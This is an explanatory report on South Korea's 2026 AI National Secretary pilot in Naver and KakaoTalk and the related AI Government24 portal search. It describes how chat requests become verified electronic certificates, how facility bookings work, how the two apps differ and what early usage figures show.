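# South Korea's AI National Secretary: government services by chat in Naver and KakaoTalk

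## What did South Korea launch in March 2026?

The AI National Secretary (AI 국민비서) is a pair of chat assistants, one in the Naver app and one in the messenger KakaoTalk, that let people in South Korea get official certificates and book public facilities. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety launched it as a pilot on 9 March 2026 with Naver and Kakao, which run the two apps. English-language reports also call it the AI Citizen Secretary or the AI National Assistant. On the same day, the ministry launched a separate pilot, AI Government24, on its own public-services portal, where people can describe what they need in everyday words and be directed to the right service.

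The opening ceremony for the AI National Secretary took place in Pangyo Techno Valley, a cluster of technology firms south of Seoul. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Just Say "Issue My Certificate" on Naver or Kakao App* (2026), the minister, Yoon Ho-jung, attended with the chief executives of Naver and Kakao, the vice chair of the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee and about 150 citizens. Kakao published its announcement the next day. Lee, a reporter for the technology outlet DigitalToday, says the service started on 10 March, but the ministry's pilot formally opened on the 9th and most accounts use that date.

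Both assistants offered the same two services, and neither required a new app. Users could request about 100 kinds of electronic certificate, which are official digital documents that the recipient can verify. They could also search for and book more than 1,200 public sports facilities, meeting rooms and similar spaces across the country through Share Nuri, a government booking service. Naver put its assistant behind a button in its app's "My" tab, and Kakao put its own in a KakaoTalk channel, which is an account that an organisation runs inside the messenger.

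The Asia Business Daily illustrated the change with a man who needs to give his bank a copy of his resident registration. Before March he would have gone to a community centre or logged in to the government's website. Now he types a request in his own words, such as "Issue my certificate", into an app he already has, authenticates once and receives the same document.

### The ministry, the portal and the certificate

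The ministry (행정안전부 in Korean) covers more than its English name suggests. It divided its 2025 work into three main fields: public safety, the regions and local government, and digital government (행정안전부, 2025). A later draft regulation from the ministry would turn its Digital Government Innovation Office into an AI Government Office, which suggests that its priorities have moved toward AI.

Its best-known digital product is Government24 (정부24), the portal for finding, applying for and receiving public services and documents. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *Korea's Digital Government Exhibition Hall*, an English exhibition guide, reports about 12,000 services from central agencies, local governments and public institutions, and about 1,300 that people can apply for, track or receive through Government24. At a briefing on 30 June 2026, the ministry acknowledged that people had struggled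 to find a procedure or benefit on the old portal if they did not know its exact official name, as 한 (2026) reported in *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화*.

Nearly every demonstration of the new services features the resident registration certificate (주민등록등본), an official record of a person's registered address and household that banks and public offices often require. For example, people often need it when they borrow to rent a home. Under *jeonse*, a common Korean lease, the tenant gives the landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent and often borrows the money, so the lender asks for documents. Users of the Naver assistant praised it for making these documents easier to get, according to 서울신문's *“대출 서류 떼줘” 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026). Officials at the June briefing named the certificate among the documents in high demand, even though the ministry runs a system for agencies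 to share data so that people don't have to bring one office what another already holds.

### Why Naver and KakaoTalk

Naver is a South Korean search portal whose app also offers maps, bookings and shopping. KakaoTalk is the country's everyday messenger. *카톡서 "나한테 맞는 복지 혜택 알려줘"⋯카카오 '모두의 AI'로 생활 속 질문 '척척'* (정, 2026) reports that a Kakao manager put the app's user base at about 50 million in October 2026. AFP's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026) gives the country's population as 51 million. The Kakao figure is the company's own, and the number of users may differ from the number of residents who use the app. Even if the true number is well below 50 million, most residents could probably use a government service in KakaoTalk without installing a new app.

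Each assistant runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text that interprets requests and writes replies. Naver uses its own model, HyperCLOVA X, and Kakao uses its own, Kanana. A language model alone could explain what a resident registration certificate is but could not issue one, so the companies needed an AI agent, which is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out steps as well as answer. The connection typically runs through an API, a defined interface through which one computer system requests data or actions from another. When a user asks for a certificate, the model identifies the document, and the government's systems supply it.

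Many Koreans were already used to talking to AI chatbots when the service launched. AFP, citing the market research firm Wiseapp-Retail, reported that about half the population used generative AI apps in February 2026, and nearly 23 million people used ChatGPT.

### The National Secretary of 2021

The name "National Secretary" is almost five years older than the AI version. Naver and Kakao began carrying the ministry's National Secretary notification service on 29 March 2021, Buaeri reported at the time in *Naver and Kakao Launch Ministry of the Interior and Safety's 'National Secretary'*. People chose which notices to receive as app messages: traffic fines, driving licence renewals, health check-up dates or scholarship applications. From 1 April the service also sent vaccination details to people aged 75 and over.

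*Innovation for Intelligent Public Services*, a slide deck from early 2022, gives the planners' reasons. People had trouble finding the right government system by themselves, agencies made too little use of the private apps people already used, and many public bodies wanted chatbots but few had built a good one. Almost the same reasons could be given for the 2026 pilot.

The service far exceeded its target of one million subscriptions by the end of 2021, in large part because of the pandemic. Subscriptions had passed 11 million by September 2021, when notices about COVID-19 relief payments began, and stood at 14.16 million in February 2022. Of the 12.74 million subscribers counted in the deck for the relief payments, 58% used Toss, a finance app. The two companies that now run the AI pilot had smaller shares, with 26% for KakaoTalk and 14% for Naver.

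According to *1900만 명 쓰는 국민비서…생활밀착형 행정 알림 19종 확대* (한, 2026), the notification service had more than 19 million cumulative members by 25 November 2026 and sent 130 kinds of notice, 19 of them new that year, through 21 apps. The membership figure covers sign-ups since 2021 and does not show how many people still read the notices.

The 2021 service also had chatbots, which answered enquiries on 11 subjects, from recreational forests to the Personal Information Protection Act, according to dgovkorea.go.kr, the government's English-language site on its digital services. The chatbots identified what a question was about and looked up matching material in knowledge bases, which are stores of information prepared in advance for each subject, rather than generating answers. Users could also pay fines through the service, but the agency started that exchange by sending a notice. With the AI National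 Secretary, the user starts the exchange and can phrase the request in any way.

### The agreements of October 2025

The ministry, Naver and Kakao announced the AI version on 27 October 2025, when they signed agreements at the Government Seoul Office. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Kakao Join Hands with Ministry of the Interior and Safety*, the companies agreed to offer public services through AI agents, Naver in its app and on its website and Kakao in KakaoTalk. The pilot would cover the same two functions that opened in March: issuing and submitting electronic certificates, and reserving idle public facilities. At the signing, "AI National Secretary" was still a tentative name.

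Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said at the signing that the company already offered more than ten public services, including tickets for SRT high-speed trains and a check for unclaimed tax refunds. She was referring to Digital Service Opening, the ministry's programme for offering public services to private apps through APIs. Kakao planned to connect the APIs of various public institutions to its own AI using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI National Secretary' to Launch on KakaoTalk*. The company also said that people would need neither a separate app nor a login. The launched version needs no separate app, but users must still prove who they are before they receive a certificate.

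Both companies planned to open the pilot "within this year", meaning 2025, but it opened more than two months into 2026. In its launch release, Kakao (2026) mentioned the October agreement but not the missed date, and the press reports of the launch by Lee and The Asia Business Daily don't explain the delay.

A fire in the government's data centre in Daejeon may have caused the delay, but this is a guess. It broke out on 26 September 2025 while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room. The fire halted all 709 government systems housed there, and full recovery took 95 days, until 30 December, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). A ministry busy restoring existing systems might have postponed connecting new ones to them. The timing is evidence against this explanation, because the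 parties signed a month after the fire, during the recovery, and still promised a pilot by the end of the year. They may have underestimated the repair work, or the delay may have had a different cause, such as security checks or testing.

### Telling the services apart

Government24+ is a portal, and AI Government24 is a feature within it. The ministry relaunched Government24 as Government24+ on 10 July 2025, after a trial that began in April (The Asia Business Daily, *Key Functions No Longer Require Separate Authentication... Government24+ Launches on the 10th*). The plus sign stood for easier access to other agencies' sites, which people could now enter from the portal without authenticating again. The relaunched portal did not yet use AI, and the vice minister, Kim Min-jae, described AI-based search as a future improvement.

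That improvement came on 8 March 2026, when the ministry announced a revamp of Government24+ with conversational guidance, according to KIDI's *정책 소식* (2026), a policy digest from the Korea Insurance Development Institute. Users could now type that they had just moved house and ask what to do next. The system would list the relevant services and procedures, and ask a clarifying question if the request was vague. By the June briefing the ministry was calling this pilot AI Government24. Officials and reporters often drop the plus sign from the portal's name, as this report does.

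When it launched, AI Government24 could find a service and lead the user to the application, but it could not issue documents in the chat. The ministry plans to add that feature in stages from the end of 2026. The Naver and Kakao assistants could issue about a hundred types of certificate in the chat from the start.

AI for All (모두의 AI), a project under another ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, has a confusingly similar purpose. It aims to give every resident free AI agents. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao lead it with government support and plan to open it in December 2026, according to *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시… 공공데이터 접근 권한 등 기준 정비해야* (이, 2026). Kakao is involved in both projects, inside the same messenger, and its standard example for AI for All is a user asking which welfare benefits apply to them, which would suit AI Government24 just as well.

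| Service | Operator | Opened | What it does | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Secretary notification service | The ministry, through private apps | 29 March 2021 | Sends official reminders and notices | No |
| Government24 (since July 2025 also Government24+) | The ministry | Relaunched 10 July 2025 | Portal for finding, applying for and receiving services and documents | Only in AI Government24 |
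| AI National Secretary | Naver and Kakao, with the ministry | 9 March 2026 (pilot) | Issues certificates and books public facilities by chat | Yes |
| AI Government24 | The ministry | 9 March 2026 (pilot) | Finds services from everyday questions and leads to the application | Yes |
| AI for All | SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, with the Ministry of Science and ICT | Planned for December 2026 | General AI agents, free to residents | Yes |

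The mix-ups matter most for usage figures. The 28.48 million cumulative users that the ministry reported in June 2026 belong to AI Government24, and the 19 million members reported in November belong to the notification service. Neither number measures how many people have used the assistants in Naver and KakaoTalk. Even the trade press confuses the services, as in 한's November article on the notification service, which carries a screenshot of Kakao's AI National Secretary. The names will probably get harder to keep apart, because the ministry intends to link Government24, the National Secretary and its benefit alerts in a single service from 2027. *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입* (박, 2026) reported that the ministry also calls this service the AI National Secretary.

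## How does a chat request become an official certificate?

When the man whose bank wants a copy of his resident registration types "issue my resident registration certificate" in Naver or KakaoTalk, an older government system creates the document. *전자문서지갑과 전자증명서를 이용한 비대면 주택담보대출 도입에 관한 연구* (2019), a paper by 최동준 and 김상봉 on using electronic certificates for mortgages, describes that system's process in seven steps. It covers the ministry's design just before launch, so some details may have changed since.

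The bank is a realistic recipient. According to a government white paper that 최 and 김 cite, people handed 163 million official documents to financial institutions, or 37.1% of all those they obtained from government offices.

### Choosing the document

The model first has to match the man's words to one of about 100 kinds of certificate. People easily confuse two South Korean residence records, the certificate (등본), which covers a household, and the extract (초본), which covers one person. A mortgage can require the extract as well as the certificate. 최 and 김 explain that the lawyer or scrivener who registers the mortgage asks for the extract to check the borrower's address, even though the registry office can look it up. If the man types only "my residence papers", the model has to ask which record he means or guess.

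Lee reported that Naver's assistant can explain how certificates differ and what they cost, with links to its sources. KakaoTalk users have also been able to speak their requests since May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Just Say 'Issue My Certificate'... Kakao Adds Voice Feature*.

The man may also have to decide what the certificate shows. People using the government's self-service kiosks once had to choose each item to include. In January 2020 the ministry introduced a simpler version at more than 4,200 kiosks, where users only had to say what the document was for, as Jo reported in *Resident Registration Certificate and Extract Self-Service Issuance*. A chat assistant could also select the items based on the document's purpose, and the word "bank" might be enough for it to do so. However, neither Kakao's launch release nor Lee's account of the two launches explains how the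 assistants set these options. The model might infer them from the conversation, or the app might show an ordinary form. The options affect privacy because a certificate with every item included may give the bank more information about the household than it needs.

### Eligibility and identity

According to Kakao, the assistant in KakaoTalk gives guidance on eligibility, takes the user through authentication, and then issues the document. Before authentication, the assistant has no proof of who the man is, so it probably can't check his records, but it can tell him whether the service offers the certificate and who may request it. According to Lee, Naver's assistant checks that it has the information needed to issue the document. Any check against the man's records would have to happen after authentication, in conventional government software. The launch accounts don't describe this check.

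Conventional software also handles authentication. The model can prompt the man to prove his identity, but it doesn't verify the proof. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (2026), a single authentication would be enough. The article doesn't name the method, and neither do Kakao and Lee.

On Naver, users most likely prove their identity with the Naver certificate, which the company's earlier document service used. This certificate is a digital credential, separate from the official documents that users request. Boo's *Certificate Gamechanger* explains that users get one by logging in and passing a mobile phone identity check, and can then use a fingerprint instead of a password. The certificate relies on public-key cryptography, according to Buaeri's *Naver Officially Enters Certificate Market*. The user's secret key produces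 a signature, which other systems check with a matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures, so those systems can't forge them.

The government's mobile ID has the same legal force as the physical card, but people still can't use it fully for online identity checks. *세금으로 만든 모바일 신분증, 부처 칸막이에 막혀 '반쪽' 전락* (김시소, 2026) attributes this to one ministry running identity cards while another regulates online identity checks. In July 2026, a lawmaker proposed an amendment to the Electronic Government Act that might resolve this, but it was still in committee on 17 November. If the assistants authenticate people as Naver's older service did, the government is relying on a private company to establish who is asking for an official document.

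### The ministry's system creates the certificate

Naver's assistant connects to the ministry's electronic certificate issuance and distribution system, Lee reported. The model does little after this point. In the 2019 design, the ministry's distribution centre contacts the agency that holds the man's record, receives the data and issues the certificate. The centre puts raw data into the official form and generates a PDF, and it converts any file that arrives in a non-standard format. The finished certificate contains the form, the data and an official timestamp, and comes with a machine-readable version that a bank can process without retyping it.

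Kakao's launch release doesn't name the system behind its assistant, but a trade fair demonstration suggests it is the same government system Naver uses. At the fair, in June 2026, Kakao let visitors issue and submit certificates and check the ones stored in the digital wallet, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Unveils 'AI National Secretary'... Issue Electronic Certificates via KakaoTalk*.

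This arrangement makes an invented certificate very unlikely. Language models sometimes make up facts, and one could state a wrong address in the chat. The certificate would still show the address from the government's register, because the model doesn't write it. The model can still request the wrong document, pick the wrong recipient or describe the certificate inaccurately. If the register contains a mistake, the system will copy it into a genuine certificate.

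These conclusions are based on the design of the ministry's system. The launch accounts don't specify the exact request each assistant sends to the system, or whether the user sees that request first.

### The wallet and the bank

The certificate goes to the man's digital document wallet, a government-run store where people keep electronic certificates and send them to others. Each wallet has its own address, somewhat like an email address. In the 2019 design, people set up a wallet in the Government24 app and chose it as the delivery method when they requested a document. They received a message on their phone when the certificate was ready. Kakao and Lee don't explain whether first-time users of the AI assistants have to set up a wallet themselves or the app does it for them.

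최 and 김 list three ways to submit a certificate from the wallet:

- find the recipient by name
- enter the recipient's wallet address, or scan a QR code at its counter
- create a link that works once and send it by text message or KakaoTalk

Naver's assistant can send the document directly to recipients that have registered in advance, such as banks. The model may identify the bank from the conversation, but conventional software delivers the file. The bank's server can collect certificates automatically, or an employee can log in to the wallet's website and download them.

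Even then, the loan officer may not have the document. The certificate is sent separately from the loan application, so someone at the bank has to match the two, and 최 and 김 warned that either could arrive without the other. According to them, the QR code at a bank's counter identified the bank but not the department or employee handling the case. Banks can reduce this problem by having customers submit certificates through the bank's own app. Hana Bank's *기업서류함* (2026), a guide to its document service for companies, directs sole proprietors to a feature that submits Government24 certificates from the wallet section of the bank's app, without a chat assistant.

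### How the bank knows the certificate is genuine

Forged certificates were a problem long before AI chatbots. In 2005, people printed documents issued online at home and handed over the paper. On 23 September that year, a demonstration at a parliamentary audit showed that people could falsify the data in 21 kinds of these documents, including the resident registration certificate. Within a week, the ministry's predecessor, the tax and customs services and the Supreme Court had suspended online issuing.

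An electronic certificate has a protection against tampering that paper lacks. When the system issues one, it computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's entire contents. Changing a single digit of the address would produce a different hash. A timestamp from the ministry's verification centre links the hash to the time of issue. The bank's software can compute the hash again from the file it received, and if the two hashes don't match, someone has altered the document.

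The system also records hashes on a blockchain, according to *Korea's Smart City Solutions*, a catalogue of Korean public technology. Each block of records includes the hash of the block before it, so anyone who changed an old entry would also have to change every later block. This makes it harder to tamper with the record that banks check certificates against. The blockchain probably adds only modest security, because it can't show that the original information was correct and the timestamp already reveals changes to the file. In 2019 최 and 김 called the blockchain a new approach whose results remained to be seen.

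최 and 김 were more concerned about everyday office software. Standard PDF viewers marked the ministry's timestamp as unverified, and checking it properly required a particular viewer, a plug-in and a live connection to the ministry's system. Bank employees whose computers had no internet access couldn't check a certificate at all. They recommended that the bank's server check each certificate on arrival and store the result for staff to see.

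In the 2019 design, the PDF that people could download from the wallet was only for viewing. It had a password, and adding a password to a timestamped file makes the file look altered, so the system left out the verification data. If the man emailed that copy to his bank, it would look right, but the bank couldn't confirm that it was genuine.

### What the chat assistant adds

Naver users could get official certificates in the app four years before the AI National Secretary. Kang reported in *Get Online Certificates and Submit Offline with Just the Naver App* that the company opened its electronic certificate service on 7 April 2022 with 17 kinds of document, including resident registration, driving records and proof of tax payments, and planned to offer 61 by the end of the year. Users proved their identity with the Naver certificate and could submit the documents to public institutions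 and banks. The service used the government's wallet. It had no chat agent, so users had to find the document themselves.

Certificates in the app, the wallet and submission to banks already existed before the 2026 assistant, which lets people ask in their own words, answers questions about which document they need, and takes them from request to submission in one conversation.

The AI National Secretary also covers more documents than Naver did in 2022, but probably not because of AI, since the ministry had been expanding the range for years. In June 2020 it planned to go from 13 kinds of electronic certificate to 100 by the end of the year, according to Jo's *Submitting Electronic Certificates When Applying for Bank Credit Loans*. By 2024 the system offered 435 kinds, and people could request 70 of them through private apps such as Naver, Kakao and Toss, according to *Korea's Smart City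 Solutions*. The assistants still offered about 100 in September 2026, according to 한's *국민연금도 카톡으로 묻고 신청한다* (2026).

### Three ways to get the same certificate

| Task | Community centre | Government24 with the wallet | AI National Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the service | Travel to the centre | Open the portal or its app | Open Naver or KakaoTalk |
| Prove identity | Show an identity card | Log in | Authenticate once, after making the request |
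| Choose the document | Ask at the counter | Find the service, set the options and select the wallet | Type a request and answer any questions |
| Receive it | Collect a paper copy | Open the wallet | Receive it electronically |
| Give it to the bank | Deliver, scan or photograph it | Select the bank and send | Name or select the bank and send |

Each route involves about five tasks, so the assistant doesn't eliminate many steps. It saves at least one trip to the community centre, but compared with Government24, it mainly saves users from searching for the right page and settings. The ministry's promise of a single authentication is less impressive than it sounds, since Government24 users also authenticate by logging in.

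Much of the benefit of electronic certificates came before the chat assistants. The official forecast put the public's savings at about 514 billion won a year, 97% of it from the cost of travelling to collect and deliver documents. Anyone who already used the wallet through Government24 or Naver's 2022 service had stopped making those trips, so the assistant saves them a little time at most. It could help more when someone doesn't know the name of the document or gets lost in the portal's menus, but that advantage may shrink once AI Government24 can issue documents by chat.

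### Where the process can stop

If authentication fails, the man gets no certificate, even if the model interpreted his request correctly. Someone who can't pass the mobile phone check can't get a Naver certificate in the first place. The launch accounts don't include another way to prove identity within the chat, so he might have to switch to Government24 or visit an office.

He may also need a document that the assistants don't cover. They cover about 100 kinds, less than a quarter of the 435 that the government's system offered in 2024. For most of the rest, he would have to use Government24 or the agency that issues the document. A good assistant would tell him so at the start and link to the right page, but Kakao and Lee don't describe what happens then.

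The recipient can also be an obstacle. A large bank may have a server that collects certificates automatically, but a small landlord may never have heard of the wallet. The one-time link helps because, in the 2019 design, the sender could pass it on in an ordinary message. If the recipient insists on paper, the chat doesn't help, and the man has to print the certificate from Government24 or get a copy from a kiosk or community centre.

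Some loans need documents from more than one person. When a couple own a home together, each has to send their own certificates to the bank. In the 2019 design, neither could see whether the other had done so, and the bank had to combine the documents into one application. An assistant that talks to one authenticated user at a time doesn't solve these problems.

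## How do the Naver and Kakao assistants differ?

The two assistants offer the same certificates and public facilities, so they differ mainly in how people reach them and in what each app adds. Naver's was more complete at launch because users could book a facility without switching to another service. Kakao has since added more.

### Naver's assistant

Naver connected a chat agent that runs on HyperCLOVA X to the government's services. People can reach it through the button in the "My" tab or, as Lee reported for DigitalToday, through a banner in the search results of Naver Place, the company's directory of local businesses and venues. The banner may matter more than the button for bookings, because someone who wants a badminton court will probably search for one and may never have heard of the AI National Secretary. The October 2025 plan also included access through Naver's website, which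 Lee doesn't mention.

When users ask how certificates differ or what they cost, Naver's assistant answers with AI Briefing, a search feature that generates a short answer and shows its sources, so users can check a fee before relying on it. Lee doesn't say whether Naver limits the sources to official pages, which matters because an old blog post could list an outdated fee.

In June 2025, Naver said the share of searches that showed AI Briefing had tripled since the feature launched and would reach 20% within the year (The Asia Business Daily, *Naver to Add 'AI' Tab for Instant Conversations with AI in Search*). Naver also sells advertising in AI Briefing (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition*). The launch reports don't mention any advertising in the government assistant.

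### Kakao's assistant

Kakao's assistant runs in an ordinary chat window. Users add an official KakaoTalk channel called "Guppi, the National Secretary" (some English reports spell it Gubbi or Goopy) and send it messages. At first they had to know that the channel existed, but since May 2026 they have also been able to open the assistant from an icon in KakaoTalk's "More" tab.

Kakao's assistant runs on Kanana, with a separate filter for harmful content. Kakao configured the assistant with its own AI Agent Builder but hasn't explained what the builder did. Such tools usually let developers write an agent's instructions and choose which outside software it can call, which would fit Kakao's earlier plan to connect the APIs of many public institutions. If the builder works that way, Kakao could add a new service without rebuilding the assistant.

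Naver's cloud division has a similar tool, but agencies would use it for their own office work. In August 2026 the division showed government officials a product provisionally named EASY, which turns a plain-language description of a task into a working agent without coding, according to 최 (2026), in *[현장] 네이버클라우드, 공공업무 AI '검색-문서-에이전트' 3박자 혁신 구축*. Lee doesn't name the tool that Naver used to build the public assistant.

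### Booking a sports hall

A woman looking for a public sports hall for a Saturday badminton game should find the same halls in either app, because both assistants take their listings from Share Nuri, which Kakao's English release calls e-Share. The table shows what Naver and Kakao have described for each step.

| Step | Naver, since March 2026 | Kakao, March to May 2026 | Kakao, since 14 May 2026 |
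|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a hall | In the assistant, with Naver Place | In the chat | In the chat, by text or voice |
| See free dates and fees | In the assistant | Not described | Not described separately |
| Send the booking request | In the assistant | On an external service | In the chat |
| Change or cancel | In the assistant | Not described | Not described |
| After booking | Suggestions for nearby restaurants | Not described | Not described |

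Kakao's accounts of the early version conflict. In its March release, the company said the assistant handled everything "from search to reservation in one step". When Kakao announced the May update, DigitalToday reported that users had previously had to switch to an external service, and The Asia Business Daily specified that this was to finalise the reservation. The later account is more credible, since Kakao had no reason to invent a weakness in its own product. The March version probably found a hall in the chat and then gave the user a link to finish the booking elsewhere.

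That handover could have lost some users, because a person who followed a link out of KakaoTalk might have had to log in again or look up the same hall and date a second time. The May update removed this step. Kakao's software now makes the booking as well as finding the page for it, which brings the service closer to a full agent. Yoo Yong-ha, who leads the work at Kakao, described the change as a move "from guidance to execution".

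If the woman's game is called off, she can cancel her booking in Naver's assistant. Neither Kakao's March release nor the two reports on the May update mention changes or cancellations, so a KakaoTalk user may have to go to Share Nuri itself. This matters because Share Nuri is meant to get idle facilities used, and a public hall may stay empty if the person who booked it can't easily cancel.

Some of the facilities charge a fee, but Lee and Kakao don't say whether users of either app pay it in the chat. They also don't say whether bookings in either app are final at once or need staff approval.

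After a user books a hall, Naver's assistant recommends nearby restaurants, using the reviews and location data in Naver Place. The recommendations may be useful, but they are also the clearest case of Naver using a public service to bring people to the commercial part of its app. Kakao has announced nothing comparable.

### Voice

Kakao promised a voice function in March and delivered it on 14 May. It works for both of the assistant's original services, so users can say "Issue a resident registration certificate" or "Book a tennis court" instead of typing.

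서울신문 reported in August that voice had made the service more accessible to people who struggle with digital technology. That is plausible for someone who finds a phone keyboard hard to use, but Kakao hasn't published any test of it, such as whether older users complete more requests by voice. The reports on the update cover only spoken commands, so it is unclear whether the assistant also replies aloud. If it doesn't, people with poor eyesight will benefit less. Voice also doesn't make authentication easier.

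At the June expo where Kakao demonstrated the assistant, visitors used it by touching a screen, according to *Kakao to Unveil KakaoTalk-Based 'AI National Secretary' at Public AI Expo* (Lee So-hyun, 2026). So voice seems to add to typing and tapping rather than replace them.

Naver doesn't appear to have added voice to its assistant. When the ministry described both services' progress in September, it mentioned voice only for Kakao's, as 한 reported. Naver did recently add voice input to AI Tab, its conversational search, and said it works reliably even with background noise, so it could probably extend the feature to the government service without much trouble. For now, Naver users can presumably dictate requests with their phone's keyboard.

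### Has Naver connected the assistant to AI Tab?

When the assistant launched in March, Naver planned to link it with AI Tab, which Naver describes as an integrated agent, so that it could offer people public services relevant to their situation. For example, AI Tab could answer a question about moving house and then offer the documents the move requires.

Naver launched AI Tab itself on time, opening a trial for paying members at the end of April 2026 and releasing it to everyone at the end of June. 정 reported in July that it had passed 10 million users about three weeks after the full release.

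However, there is no public sign that Naver has made the connection. The version released in June shows maps and open booking slots inside an answer, as in Edaily's example of a request for a wine bar with a table for three at 8 p.m. According to Edaily's report on the roadmap, Naver planned to add links to AI Briefing and to Smart Lens, its image search, in the third quarter, followed by property listings in August. Naver also promised a health agent by the end of the year. In December, 정 listed flight bookings, shopping history and saved places among the information that AI Tab can already use. None of these accounts mentions certificates or the AI National Secretary.

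This is fairly good evidence that the plan has slipped, since a link to government services would be an obvious selling point for AI Tab and Naver has had several chances to announce one. Even if AI Tab can't pass requests to the government assistant, it might still show some public halls when people ask for somewhere to play, because Naver linked Share Nuri with Naver Place.

In August, Naver's cloud division also said it would connect AI Tab to Naver Works, a set of office tools that the ministry and two other government bodies have adopted. Officials could then search for recent policy news and have the system compare it with their internal documents. This may help them do their jobs, but it doesn't give the public a new way to request a certificate.

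Both companies are also preparing more general agents, so the government assistants may move. Naver plans a separate app that makes bookings and purchases, and Kakao plans a limited trial of Kanana Space, which would send messages, manage schedules and change settings inside KakaoTalk, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 네이버·카카오도 전열 정비⋯AI 비서 주도권 경쟁 격화*. People who get used to one agent for everything may not want to open another for official documents. Neither company has said how the AI National Secretary would work with these agents.

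### What is known about the models

HyperCLOVA X and Kanana are both families of models. Neither Kakao's release nor Lee's launch report identifies the version that runs the assistant, so it is hard to apply published test results to the service.

Naver released a new HyperCLOVA X model in February 2025, about a year before the launch. It scored 79.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving across 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics, according to The Asia Business Daily's *New HyperClova X Model Released... Naver Joins 'Low-Cost High-Performance' Competition*. The model had about 40% as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as its predecessor, and Naver said its operating costs had fallen by more than 50%. In its announcement, Naver presented the lower cost as a way to build AI into services with tens of millions of daily users.

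In April 2025 Naver released three smaller HyperCLOVA X models that other developers could use commercially for free. They beat Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on Korean-language tests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Releases AI Lightweight Models as Open Source*. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X to be Released as Free Open Source for Commercial Use* (2025) says businesses could run them without investing heavily in graphics processors. Naver hasn't said that the government assistant uses any of these models, and the assistant may well use a newer one.

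Kakao's launch release gives no test results for Kanana. At the June expo, Kakao also used the name for chat summaries, an image generator and the safety filter, among other things. A good score for one Kanana model would therefore be little evidence of the assistant's quality unless Kakao confirmed that the assistant uses that model.

Even if the version were known, general scores would be a limited guide to how well a model picks documents. A model could do well in physics and still confuse the household certificate with the individual extract. A fairly small model with lower scores might do well after some adaptation, because picking one document out of a hundred is a narrow task. Both companies adapted their models for public services, according to The Asia Business Daily. A useful test would give each assistant a large set of realistic requests, including vague ones and ones for documents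 it doesn't offer, and count how often it chose correctly. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

### How many people use them?

Neither assistant seems to have public user numbers or completion rates (the share of people who finish a request they start). The published figures count what the assistants offer. Seoul Shinmun's August summary says that Naver's assistant "handled" about 100 kinds of document and 1,200 kinds of facility booking, which could be mistaken for the number of transactions. The ministry gave the same two figures in September, six months after the launch.

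The silence is a little surprising, because the ministry published user numbers for AI Government24 after about three months. It could probably count at least the certificates that people obtain through Naver, since its own system issues them. Completion rates would need data from Naver and Kakao, because a request may never reach the government's system if someone gives up during authentication or can't explain which document they want.

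Without these figures, nobody outside the project can tell which assistant works better. Kakao's has more features and, because so many people use KakaoTalk, more potential users, but many of them may never have opened the channel. Naver's may attract fewer people and still complete more bookings, because people come across it while they are already searching for a place to go. The ministry chose Kakao's assistant for the first pension services in September, which suggests some confidence in it, although Kakao may just have been ready sooner.

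## What does the AI in Government24 do, and how do people use it?

The ministry has published much more about AI Government24, the conversational search on its own portal, than about the assistants in Naver and KakaoTalk. At its 30 June briefing, the ministry reported 28.48 million cumulative users in about three months. But 93% of queries were keyword searches, and only 7% were the everyday sentences the ministry had in mind.

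### Searching without the official name

According to a 2026 DigitalToday article, South Korea's digital government ranks among the best in the world, but people have found it less intuitive than private apps. On Government24, they had to work through list-style menus or search for a service by its official name. *AI 민원부터 AI 순찰차·재해복구까지…미래 행정기술 총출동* (남, 2026) describes an example that the ministry demonstrated at a trade fair in June. Someone who had lost a passport used to need the term "passport reissue", but can now type "I lost my passport", and AI Government24 directs them to the right procedure.

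The ministry's favourite example, "I moved house" (나 이사했어), is harder for an ordinary search. A person who has moved needs to file a move-in report (전입신고). The two Korean phrases have no word in common, so a search that only compares words could miss the report. A language model can connect them because they appear together in the text it was trained on.

The model interprets the phrase and matches it to services in the government's records. The person then sees the procedures and benefits that may apply, along with the documents they need, and follows a link to the application page. In the March version, the person still has to fill in and submit the form themselves.

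Good recommendations depend heavily on the records behind them. According to DigitalToday, the ministry is connecting the services of 325 national, local and other public bodies. It is also working on APIs and standardised data that language models can use. If one city lists the income limit for a benefit in a table and another leaves it in a scanned notice, the model can't reliably compare the two limits.

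한 reported that the system relies on official data about procedures and services and is set not to answer when the match is weak. This suggests that it looks up matching records and has the model write a reply from them, but the ministry doesn't seem to have described the design in that much detail.

The ministry doesn't appear to have named the model either. Naver could be the supplier, because its cloud division is helping to build a shared AI platform for the whole government and showed that work at the June fair. But 남 doesn't connect the platform with AI Government24, and the model may be another company's.

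At the briefing, officials described two real exchanges. In one, a person wrote that they were 70 and lived alone, and asked what government benefits were available, misspelling the word for "benefits". AI Government24 recommended a care service and a jobs programme for older people, and linked to the applications. In the other, a user asked several questions about support during pregnancy and help with the cost of fertility treatment, and AI Government24 took the earlier questions into account when answering later ones. An ordinary keyword search would probably have struggled with both. But the ministry chose these examples, and 한's account of the briefing includes no figure for how often the recommendations were right.

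### The results of the first three months

The table shows the results that 한 reported from the briefing. The approximate numbers are calculated from the percentages.

| Measure | Reported result | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative users | 28.48 million | – |
| Cumulative queries | 30.46 million | 1.07 per counted user |
| Keyword searches | 93% of queries | 28.3 million |
| Questions in sentences | 7% of queries | 2.1 million |
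| Sentence use, teenagers and younger | 10.8% | Unknown |
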